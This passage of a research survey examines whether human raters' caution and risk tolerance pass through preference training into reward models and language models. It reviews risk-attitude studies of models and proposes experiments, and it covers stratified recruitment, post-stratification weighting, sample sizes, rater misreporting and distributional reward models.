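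Raters' caution may rarely affect the labels in a general-purpose dataset, though. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of contested pairs by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and disagreement about refusing for safety reasons in 16%. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 44% and 0%.

### From the reward to the model's behaviour

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether changing the reward changes the language model. They started with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave. With the help of a language model, they turned it into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or helps someone do harm, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward for an answer was a weighted sum of its scores on these criteria. For each question, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward, then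 fine-tuned a model on those answers.

When Gaebler and colleagues put more weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became both more helpful and more harmful. When they changed the weights on political arguments, the models' political lean shifted, even on topics that the training data didn't cover. A difference in rewards can therefore affect the finished model. But the researchers chose how far to move the weights, and the difference between a cautious and a bold rater pool might be much smaller than those changes.

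Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, came closer to testing a disposition. They replaced the human rater with a formula that has a known attitude to risk. One version values a payment of $x$ dollars at

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

or at $\ln x$ when $\gamma = 1$. A higher $\gamma$ means more caution, and a negative one means a taste for risk. Suppose lottery A pays $500 with a probability of 60% and $200 otherwise, while lottery B pays $1,000 with a probability of 30% and $50 otherwise. A chooser with $\gamma = 1$ values A like a sure $347 and B like a sure $123, and so prefers A. A chooser with $\gamma = -5$ values them like $459 and $818, and prefers B.

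Wang and colleagues used such formulas to choose between thousands of pairs of lotteries, with some randomness, and trained six models on the choices with direct preference optimization. On new lotteries, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the cautious formula ($\gamma = 1$) 92% of the time and the risk-seeking one ($\gamma = -5$) 98% of the time. Because the choices were partly random, even the correct formula would have matched only 94% and 99.9% of them. Preference training can therefore transfer a risk attitude almost completely when every label comes from the same attitude and the options differ only in risk. Human labels don't meet these conditions, because risk tolerance is only one small influence on them.

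The model's new attitude to risk also stayed mostly within the area it was trained on. On DOSPERT, the survey that Fish and colleagues gave to people, the risk-seeking version scored highest for financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. If training on human labels has the same effect, cautious ratings of medical answers could make a model more cautious about medicine and little else.

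Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can also change its attitudes on unrelated topics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but they usually gave similar answers to each other, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. A change in a model's attitudes after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that anyone behind the training data held those attitudes.

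### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing with real raters whether dispositions reach the trained model, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related questions. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

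Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

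These results suggest that differences between groups of raters can carry over to the trained model, but they provide little evidence about whether differences in caution do. Nobody measured the raters' risk tolerance or trust, and gender, politics and ethnicity are poor substitutes for either. Raters also disagreed within each group, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

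Leniency might explain part of the effect, since it doesn't cancel out when people score answers one at a time. In both comparisons on emotional awareness, the model trained on the more generous group's ratings did worse. When a group rates almost every answer as emotionally aware, its ratings provide little information for telling good answers from bad ones.

The training method mattered more than the raters did. Direct preference optimization reduced toxicity about eight times as much as an alternative method did.

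Researchers can also train a model on a group's opinions without recruiting raters from it. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 13 demographic groups, describes preference pairs based on survey data, in which the preferred reply expresses the group's most common answer and the rejected reply expresses another. This method exaggerates differences between groups because every pair favours the most common answer, even if only 40% of the group gave it, and because the researchers dropped questions on which all the groups they were comparing had the same most common answer. A model trained on such pairs can therefore give sharply different replies for different groups even if raters from those groups would mostly choose the same ones.

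### The risk attitudes of language models

Several studies have instead given risk tests to the models themselves. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned separate versions of Mistral, a small model, on examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, or on all three. They asked each version 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. They also asked each version 100 times how much of $10 it would put on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The percentages exclude refusals.

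| Training examples | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15% | 4% | 81% | $6.98 |
| Harmless | 0% | 100% | 0% | $5.00 |
| Helpful | 1% | 99% | 0% | $4.98 |
| Honest | 33% | 66% | 1% | $4.62 |
| All three | 98% | 2% | 0% | $1.82 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment with human values makes models risk-averse. Only the version trained on all three kinds of example clearly supports this. The versions trained on harmlessness or helpfulness alone may have learned to give the middle answer, since one of them bet exactly half of the money every time. The bet is also a crude test because its expected profit is zero, so a risk-neutral investor would have no preference about how much to bet and a risk-averse one would bet nothing.

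The combined version was also trained on about three times as many examples as each of the others, which could explain part of its caution. Telling it that it was a risk-loving agent did not make it less cautious. It bet $0.99, less than it had bet without the instruction. The base model barely responded to instructions either, betting $6.16 when told to be risk-loving and $5.52 when told to be risk-averse. The harmless version responded much more, betting $5.20 and $0.37.

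All of this training used fewer than 200 ready-made questions and answers, so a little fine-tuning can change a model's answers about risk. But there were no raters whose caution could have caused the change.

Wang and colleagues also gave models at different stages of training a 13-question survey from financial planning. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 25.6 afterward. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 26.9 to 22.7. Both became slightly more cautious, but the change was much smaller than Mistral's in the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues. A model that chose options at random might score near the average range of 23 to 28, so the scores before tuning may not reflect any real attitude toward risk.

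The paper also reports that models trained with RLHF fit standard economic theories of risk less well than instruction-tuned models. This result seems to rest on a mathematics model and a model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the effects of human feedback.

The broadest recent comparison is Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between pairs of investments, and swapped the order of the options to correct for a habit of favouring one position. They assumed that a model values an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, at

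$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. Qwen would value them at 4.6 and 5.9 and take the riskier one. Ministral would value them at 3.6 and 0.1 and take the safer one.

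Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. For a target of 0.0001 they measured 0.000087, and for 0.0045 they measured 0.00456, which is only about 1% off. By their standard errors, neither target lies within the 95% confidence interval, although they state that both do. Both targets were well below the model's original 0.009, so the training made it less risk-averse to two different degrees. The training signal was again a formula rather than human comparisons.

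The studies found different risk attitudes in models before training and different amounts of change after it. Ouyang and colleagues began with a base model whose answers mostly described it as risk-loving, while the untuned models of Wang and colleagues scored as average. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is average on the financial-planning survey but the second most risk-averse of the twelve models in the investment test. The tests may measure different things, as lotteries and questionnaires do in people. All three studies concern money, and none measured trust.

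### Other causes of a cautious model

If a chatbot hedges too much, its raters' caution is one possible cause, but the model could also have learned to hedge from pre-training, the instructions given to raters, company policy or feedback written by another AI.

Models from the same developer can differ in risk aversion, which is one reason to doubt that raters are the main cause. Buchanan and Foster measured a $\beta$ of 0.009 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.005 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Meta released the two together and probably trained them on much the same human feedback. If so, something else made the smaller model almost twice as risk-averse.

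Models can also be more cautious than people. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer as survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave each model a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, then had it choose between the same lotteries as that respondent. Both models chose more cautiously than the respondents. Raters who were more cautious than the public could explain this, but so could the prompt's instruction to compare the expected income carefully with the potential risks.

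Human votes don't generally favour hedging, either. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI judge marked which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as confidence. The researchers then calculated, in effect, the share of all pairs in which people chose that answer minus the share in which they chose the other one.

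| The answer… | Net share of votes |
|---|---|
| Is more confident | +10% |
| Refuses to answer | −5% |
| Admits more limitations or uncertainty | −5% |
| Has a more avoidant tone | −7% |

The figure for refusals probably understates people's dislike of them, because most pairs contain no refusal. The votes in PRISM favoured confidence too, so a model trained on such votes should hedge less. But confident answers may be correct more often. Chatbot Arena's voters are also volunteers judging answers to their own questions, and paid raters who follow safety guidelines could choose differently.

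This seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that most people preferred the more cautious model's advice. The two results are compatible if people like prudent recommendations but dislike vague wording. For example, "Don't quit your job until you have six months of savings" is cautious advice without hedging. A study of raters' caution should therefore vary the riskiness of the advice and the confidence of the wording separately.

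Company policy and AI feedback can produce caution without any human rater. In the main experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, a language model used the constitution to rank the candidate answers, and these rankings determined the initial weights on the criteria. About 60% of the 329 criteria came from the constitution's sections on avoiding harm and being helpful. A company that writes more about avoiding harm, or gives it more weight, could make a model more cautious without changing its raters. The researchers went on to train the same model that had ranked the answers, so any caution it already had could have passed into its own reward.

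Anthropic's constitution describes the behaviour the company wants, but outsiders can't tell from it how much of the training signal still comes from human labels. If most of the feedback came from AI, raters' dispositions could have little direct effect on the trained model, even if they strongly affected the human labels. Those dispositions could still have an indirect effect if the AI that gives the feedback was itself trained on human labels.

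### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether raters' caution reaches a model, a developer could train one reward model on labels from the most risk-tolerant third of raters and another on labels from the least risk-tolerant third. Both would have the same starting model and the same number of labels. The surveys and the pairs of hedged and direct answers could be the same as in the experiment proposed earlier. If the reward model trained on the cautious raters' labels gave hedged answers higher scores on new pairs than the other did, the trait would have reached the reward model. Tuning a language model with each reward model would show whether the trait also changed the finished language model.

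Two reward models trained on different groups of raters would differ somewhat even if the groups had similar dispositions. To measure how much, the developer could repeatedly split the same raters into two random groups and train a reward model on each group's data. The gap between the cautious and bold reward models would be evidence that raters' dispositions had an effect only if it were larger than nearly all of the gaps between the random pairs.

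The correlation of 0.13 from Fish and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. If it holds and preference scores follow a bell curve, the bolder answer would get about 37% of the labels from the most risk-tolerant third of raters and 27% from the least risk-tolerant third. The fitted score gaps would differ by about 0.47 points, the same as the gap in the 75% cautious pool. Later training could greatly magnify this difference. With one label per rater, the developer would need about 330 people in each third, or roughly 1,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in labels. Fewer people would be needed if each gave more labels. Fish and colleagues' data has only about 170 comparisons in each third, which is too few.

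The same experiment could test some of the rival explanations. The developer could randomly give half the raters detailed safety guidelines and the other half none. If the cautious and bold reward models differed only when raters had no guidelines, the guidelines would be overriding the raters' dispositions. This would matter in practice because most commercial raters work under instructions. Training another reward model on AI feedback about the same pairs would show whether the AI was a stronger source of caution than even the most cautious raters.

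To study interpersonal trust, the developer would instead split the raters by that trait and use only the pairs in which the user's honesty matters. The developer could then give the trained language models an investment test like Buchanan and Foster's to see whether caution learned from hedged answers also affects their decisions about money.

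## Stratified recruitment and reweighting

A developer with too many cautious raters can recruit a more balanced pool (stratified recruitment) or give the cautious raters' labels less weight (reweighting). Either way, the developer first has to decide what mix of raters would be right. The general public's mix, the obvious target, suits only some purposes.

### What the raters are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have. Under *extension*, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at. Under *evidence*, they help the developer find something out, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community considers offensive. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. These roles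 have different implications for risk tolerance.

| Role of the raters | Whose labels should count more | What a rater's unusual caution is |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Those who judge as the developer would | An error, unless the developer shares it |
| Evidence about a fact | Those who are more often right | An error, if it makes them misjudge the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | Those from groups the pool underrepresents | Information about the community |
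| Authority | Those from groups the pool underrepresents | A vote |

In the earlier pool, 75% of raters are cautious and the fitted score gap is 0.47 points in favour of the hedged answer. A developer who wants raters to extend her own judgement should use only the labels from raters who share her risk tolerance, which makes the gap 1 if she is cautious and −1 if she is tolerant. If the labels are meant to represent a public that is half cautious, the correct gap is 0.

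For factual questions, weighting raters to match the public can be a mistake. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time should then count about 2.6 times as much as a layperson who is right 70% of the time. Shared caution makes errors dependent, because raters who all regard any dose as dangerous make the same mistake. Coyne argues that variety matters more than proportional representation here, since people in different situations notice different harms.

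Treating raters' judgments as evidence about a community leads to the same weights as treating them as authoritative, but the two differ in when the developer may replace those judgments. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks may replace the raters with a better survey, or with a few people who are good at predicting public opinion. If the raters have authority, the developer can't set their verdict aside just because a different method would have been more accurate.

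Coyne points out that OpenAI openly said it was aligning InstructGPT with its own researchers' preferences. Hiring contractors who agreed with those researchers made sense for that purpose, and reweighting them to match the public would have defeated it. Coyne objects to developers who present their raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while filtering them for agreement. This makes the raters appear to share responsibility for decisions the developers still control.

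A single label can combine several roles. In the painkiller question, whether the doses are correct is a matter of fact, but reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept on the user's behalf. Coyne recommends separating such questions and giving each to different raters. Pharmacists could check the doses and a representative panel could choose the level of caution. The developer would still have to decide how much each verdict counts, which Coyne leaves open.

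### Recruiting to quotas

Suppose the developer has chosen to represent a country's adults. Stratified recruitment then takes four steps:

1. Choose a trait and a question that measures it, preferably one that a large survey has already asked the public.
2. Use the survey to find what share of the public falls into each group, say 50% cautious and 50% tolerant.
3. Ask applicants the same question, and accept people from each group until its quota is full.
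4. Give both groups the same pairs, and every rater the same number of them.

Without the last step, a group's influence would depend on how much work its members did and which pairs they saw. For the survey in the second step, the developer could use the general risk question that Falk and colleagues asked in 76 countries, but people may describe themselves differently to an interviewer than on an application for paid work.

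### Reweighting the labels

If the labels already exist, the developer can use post-stratification, a standard method in opinion polling. Each rater in group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $S_g$ is its share of the pool. In the pool that is 75% cautious, a cautious rater gets a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 and a tolerant rater gets 0.50/0.25 = 2.

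In the usual training objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, every label counts equally. The weighted version is

$$\max_r \sum_j \frac{w_{i(j)}}{N_{i(j)}} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_j^+) - r(x_j,y_j^-)\big)$$

where $i(j)$ is the rater who gave label $j$, $N_{i(j)}$ is the number of labels from that rater, and $y_j^+$ is the answer they preferred. Dividing by $N_{i(j)}$ stops prolific raters from counting more than others. With 1,000 labels, one from each rater, the weighted share for the hedged answer is

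$$\frac{750 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.731 + 250 \times 2 \times 0.269}{1{,}000} = 0.50$$

The score gap falls from 0.47 to 0, and later training no longer pushes the model towards hedging.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of the result now depends on only 250 people. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, which describes Meta's software for weighting surveys, measure the loss with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

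$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{750 \times \tfrac{4}{9} + 250 \times 4} = 750$$

The effective sample size is 750, meaning the 1,000 weighted labels are as informative as 750 labels from a pool recruited in equal halves. If 40 raters had produced the labels instead of 1,000, the same calculation would apply to the raters, and the 40 would count as 30.

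The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If 90% of raters are cautious, each tolerant rater gets a weight of 5 and 1,000 labels count as 360. At 95%, the weight is 10 and the labels count as 190. If nobody in the pool is tolerant, weighting can't help. Developers can cap extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias. In the 95% pool, a cap of 5 roughly doubles the effective sample size to 370, but the weighted pool is still two-thirds cautious.

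Post-stratification also assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group in the population. Sarig and colleagues describe a sampling failure, the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which received about 2.4 million replies and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election. Its mailing lists underrepresented poorer people, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. Weighting by income could have corrected for the lists, but not for this difference in willingness to reply. Similarly, tolerant people who sign up to rate AI answers may differ from other tolerant people.

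### Why proxies fail

Few developers know how cautious their raters are, but many know their sex. Suppose the pool is 70% women, and 76.5% of the women and 71.5% of the men are cautious, which makes 75% overall. Weighting the pool to equal numbers of women and men gives

$$0.5 \times 76.5\% + 0.5 \times 71.5\% = 74\%$$

The cautious share falls by only one percentage point, but it needed to fall by 25. The score gap drops from 0.47 to 0.45. With the penalty of 0.1 used earlier, training would still multiply the odds of a hedged answer by about 91, compared with 110 before. The developer also loses precision, because 1,000 labels now give only as much precision as 840 did before.

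When weight shifts from one group to another, the cautious share changes by the size of the shift multiplied by the difference in caution between the groups. Here that is 20 points × 0.05, or one point. Demographic weighting therefore has little effect when a trait varies mostly within groups, as risk tolerance and trust do. Most of the imbalance in this example is unrelated to sex, because both women and men in the pool are far more cautious than the public.

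Saakyan and colleagues defend demographic strata as a useful proxy, partly because measuring each rater's values is costly and hard to do at scale. Using these strata is reasonable for correcting differences between demographic groups, such as experience of discrimination, but not for correcting differences in raters' caution.

Measuring caution directly works better, but a short questionnaire only partly solves the problem. Suppose one question sorts 78% of cautious people and 78% of tolerant people correctly, in line with the earlier estimate for a typical self-report question. In a pool that is 75% cautious, it would classify 64% as cautious, compared with 50% of the public. Weighting the pool to match the public would reduce the true cautious share only to 69%. Quotas based on the same question would give the same share, because many of the people who filled the tolerant places would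 be cautious. A more reliable measure, such as an average over several questions, would be worth the extra time.

### Tests on ratings and preference labels

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting under ideal conditions. They started from 3,000 tweets that many people had judged for offensive language, and simulated a population split equally between two types of rater. For each tweet, one type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original raters to call it offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount.

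Eckman and colleagues started with a balanced dataset that had six labels per tweet from each of two types of rater, then deleted three of the stricter type's labels. The post-stratification weights are 0.75 for the other type's six labels and 1.5 for the three remaining strict ones, which they multiplied by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Their method, population-aligned instance replication, applies these weights by copying labels, so each remaining strict label appeared twice. Copying adds no information, and the resulting 12 labels have an effective sample size of 8 by Kish's formula.

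They trained a small language model on each dataset and compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original raters who had called it offensive. With the unbalanced labels, the average error grew as the two types became more different. With the copied labels, the error did not grow and stayed close to that of the model trained on balanced data. All the models classified tweets as offensive or not with almost the same accuracy. For hate speech, which was much rarer, copying labels did not help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided the raters.

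The result for accuracy matters because developers often test a reward model by measuring how often it picks the answer that people preferred. The hedged answer wins in both a pool that is 60% cautious and one that is 75% cautious, so this test could miss the difference between them. But the score gap is 0.19 in the first pool and 0.47 in the second, and later training greatly magnifies the difference. To find out whether reweighting worked, a developer should compare the model's predicted probabilities with the population's actual choices.

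The simulation is also the best possible case for reweighting, because rater type caused all the systematic differences in the labels and Eckman and colleagues knew every rater's type exactly. They stress that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen characteristics are related to the labels, and that it is hard to know in advance which characteristics will be.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used real preferences from PRISM. They drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters by lottery, with quotas for seven characteristics of US adults, including age, religion and education. The lottery was designed to give every rater as fair a chance as the quotas allowed. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's labels, another on all raters' labels weighted by each rater's chance of selection, and a third on all raters' labels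 without weights. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on.

The model trained on the panel's feedback beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, while the reweighted model beat the unweighted model in only 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values, and that choosing a panel works better than reweighting the data afterwards.

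A proof by Sana and colleagues casts doubt on their second conclusion. It shows that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore represent the same population on average, so something else must explain most of the difference between 61.8% and 52.0%. It could be luck, since they trained on only one panel. It could also be repetition, since all the models trained for the same number of steps. The panel's model was trained on each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, while the others were trained on each of their 57,750 pairs about twice. Sana and colleagues found the same ranking when they trained the panel's model for fewer steps, but a better control would be a model trained on 145 people chosen without quotas, which the main comparison doesn't include.

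Even the small advantage of reweighting is hard to interpret, because the reweighted version also equalized raters' totals before applying the weights, and the unweighted version did not. The panel matched Americans' age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values", and they measured neither caution nor trust.

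Stratified recruitment and reweighting can also be combined. To rank 28 chatbots, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, in similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. This gave them enough people from small groups to study, and census weights then reduced those groups' influence to match their share of the population. On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54. The age mix of a pool can therefore change which model ranks first, although the study doesn't show whether older people were more cautious or liked a different style.

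### How many raters a developer needs

Datasets often have three to five ratings per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. They repeatedly drew samples from existing safety ratings and changed 30% of one simulated model's ratings at random. In the DICES data from 123 raters, about 1,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference if the aim was to match how people's opinions were distributed. The best split they tried was 100 raters for each of ten conversations. When they ignored which ratings came from the same person, 40 raters per conversation seemed best, but that result was too optimistic because the same person's ratings are not independent.

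Other goals call for a different split between items and raters per item. In a dataset of toxic comments, Pandita and colleagues found that one rater per comment was best for checking majority verdicts, although accounting for raters shared across comments raised the total ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to compare average errors, whereas more items and fewer raters are better for counting how often one model beats another. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating each item once ranked systems more reliably than rating half as many items twice.

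All of this concerns evaluation. A reward model learns general patterns from thousands of pairs, so the total number of different people probably matters more than the number per pair. If $n$ raters each give $m$ labels, the squared standard error of the hedged answer's share is

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

where $B$ is the variance between raters in their chance of choosing the hedged answer and $W$ is the remaining variance within raters. In a population that is half cautious and half tolerant, with the same preferences as before, $B$ is 0.053 and $W$ is 0.197. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the score gap with 1,000 labels in total.

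| Raters | Labels from each | Recruited at random | Recruited half cautious, half tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | ±0.31 | ±0.11 |
| 200 | 5 | ±0.17 | ±0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±0.12 | ±0.11 |

With random recruitment, a developer would need about 330 raters to reduce the margin of error to 0.1, however many labels each rater gave. Quotas remove the first term, the error from chance variation in the mix of raters, so 40 raters chosen by quota do as well as 1,000. Real raters also differ within each group, so the true benefit would be smaller.

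### Cost, small groups and privacy

Quotas are usually cheaper than reweighting if the developer hasn't collected the labels yet. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task of about 15 minutes, or £2.25 per person, so 1,000 people who give one label each would cost £2,250. If a quarter of applicants are tolerant, the developer has to screen 2,000 people to find 500 tolerant ones, which costs about £300 if screening takes a minute. Reweighting an unscreened pool would require 333 extra people to reach the same precision, which would cost £750. If only 5% of applicants are tolerant, the extra costs are about £1,500 for quotas and £9,600 for reweighting. These figures leave out platform fees and the work of running the study.

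Each additional trait divides the pool into smaller groups. Two levels each of caution, trust and sex, three age groups and five regions make 120 combinations. With 200 raters, many of these would contain one person or nobody, and the few people in rare groups would get very large weights. Raking avoids this by adjusting the weights one trait at a time, first to fit the population's level of caution, then its level of trust, and repeating until both fit. But it doesn't guarantee the right number of people who are both cautious and distrustful. Petrova and colleagues instead use a statistical model that pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average unless the data clearly show a difference.

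Quotas have the same problem. Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven characteristics, and the largest panel that met them all had 145 raters, so they left out about 90% of the available raters.

Weighting small groups also puts raters' privacy at risk. An unusual weight can reveal that a rater belongs to a rare group even if the developer publishes nothing else about them, and Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing weights may breach confidentiality. Raters may have particular reason to worry about a record of how cautious or distrustful they are, since an employer could use it in hiring. An outside organisation could hold the raters' answers to questions about these traits and give the developer only broad weights.

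### Raters who misreport their traits

If a trait determines who gets work, some applicants will lie about it. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* describes evidence that some workers on Mechanical Turk misstate their demographics or personality to qualify for studies. In one set of studies, between 24% and 83% of respondents were probably impostors. *Mindfulness-Based App to Reduce Stress in Caregivers of Persons With Alzheimer Disease* cites another study in which just over 12% of participants falsified their identity for money.

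The rarity of the group can explain much of this range. If 5% of applicants belong to a group and 5% of the others falsely claim to, nearly half of those who claim membership do not belong. Quotas and weights also increase the influence of rare groups the most.

A developer can check an applicant's age or nationality against a document, but not their risk tolerance, so a cautious applicant can pretend to be tolerant. Suppose a developer reserves half of the places for tolerant raters, who make up a quarter of applicants, and one in ten cautious applicants pretends to be tolerant. About 23% of the people in the tolerant places will then be cautious, and the pool will be 62% cautious instead of 50%.

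Hiding which answers lead to work should help. *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality* describes screening people through what was presented as a separate survey about sleep and diet, then later showing the main study only to those who qualified. A developer could include the risk question in a general survey, pay everyone who completes it and send invitations a few days later. Workers might eventually discover the rule by comparing their answers, and the developer would still need their consent to use those answers.

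Reweighting gives raters less reason to lie, provided that everyone gets the same work and pay whatever they answer. It doesn't prevent careless answers. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having "Syndomitis" or "Chekalism"*, 25% of 6,832 Mechanical Turk workers claimed to have a medical condition invented by the researchers, although the survey admitted only workers with good records. A question about an invented condition could identify some of these people before their answers affect the weights. But the people excluded from that survey differed from the rest in age, sex and race, so the developer should remove such raters before calculating the weights.

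## Reward models that preserve raters' disagreement

Averaging ratings produces only one score per answer, even when the pool of raters is perfectly balanced. If half of them prefer the hedged answer and half the direct one, the two answers get equal scores, and training can't give each user the answer that suits them. Pluralistic aggregation keeps these differences instead of averaging them. Its four main methods need different information about raters.

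| Method | What the developer must know | Can it find a trait that nobody measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | Nothing about the raters | No. It finds answers that divide people, but not who is on which side |
| Group rewards | Each rater's group or trait score | No |
| Latent-type model | Which labels came from the same rater | Yes, but it can't name the trait |
| Personal model | Many past labels from each person, or a written profile | Yes, for people with enough past labels |

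### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the 2023 version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For every label in which answer $a$ beat answer $b$, training minimises

$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The fraction of the time that $a$ wins is the chance that a score drawn from its bell curve is higher than one drawn from the curve for $b$. When raters split over an answer, the model can widen that answer's curve instead of moving its mean.

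Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of jailbreak pairs. One of their distributional models did worse, at 32%. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of that model's predicted scores cut the figure to 13%, so the improvement came from judging contested answers pessimistically.

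Preference labels alone don't determine how wide the spread is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer $a$, for example, the means could differ by 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these correspond to scores above $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

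$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

where $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ and $q_k$ is the share of "yes" labels. Suppose the two thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of people find an answer acceptable and 31% find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2.

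In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took these extra labels from existing reward models and from language models acting as judges. This is cheap, but the scale then depends on the models' labels, so a developer who wants to know how much people disagree would need to get the extra labels from people.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent two opposed camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, get around this with the technique behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise $\varepsilon$ to a known score $r_0$ and teach a small network to predict the noise, by minimising

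$$\left\|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t,\; h\big)\right\|^2$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the score survives at noise level $t$, and $h$ is a language model's internal representation of the question and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Doing this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a simpler alternative that assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, and can also produce several peaks.

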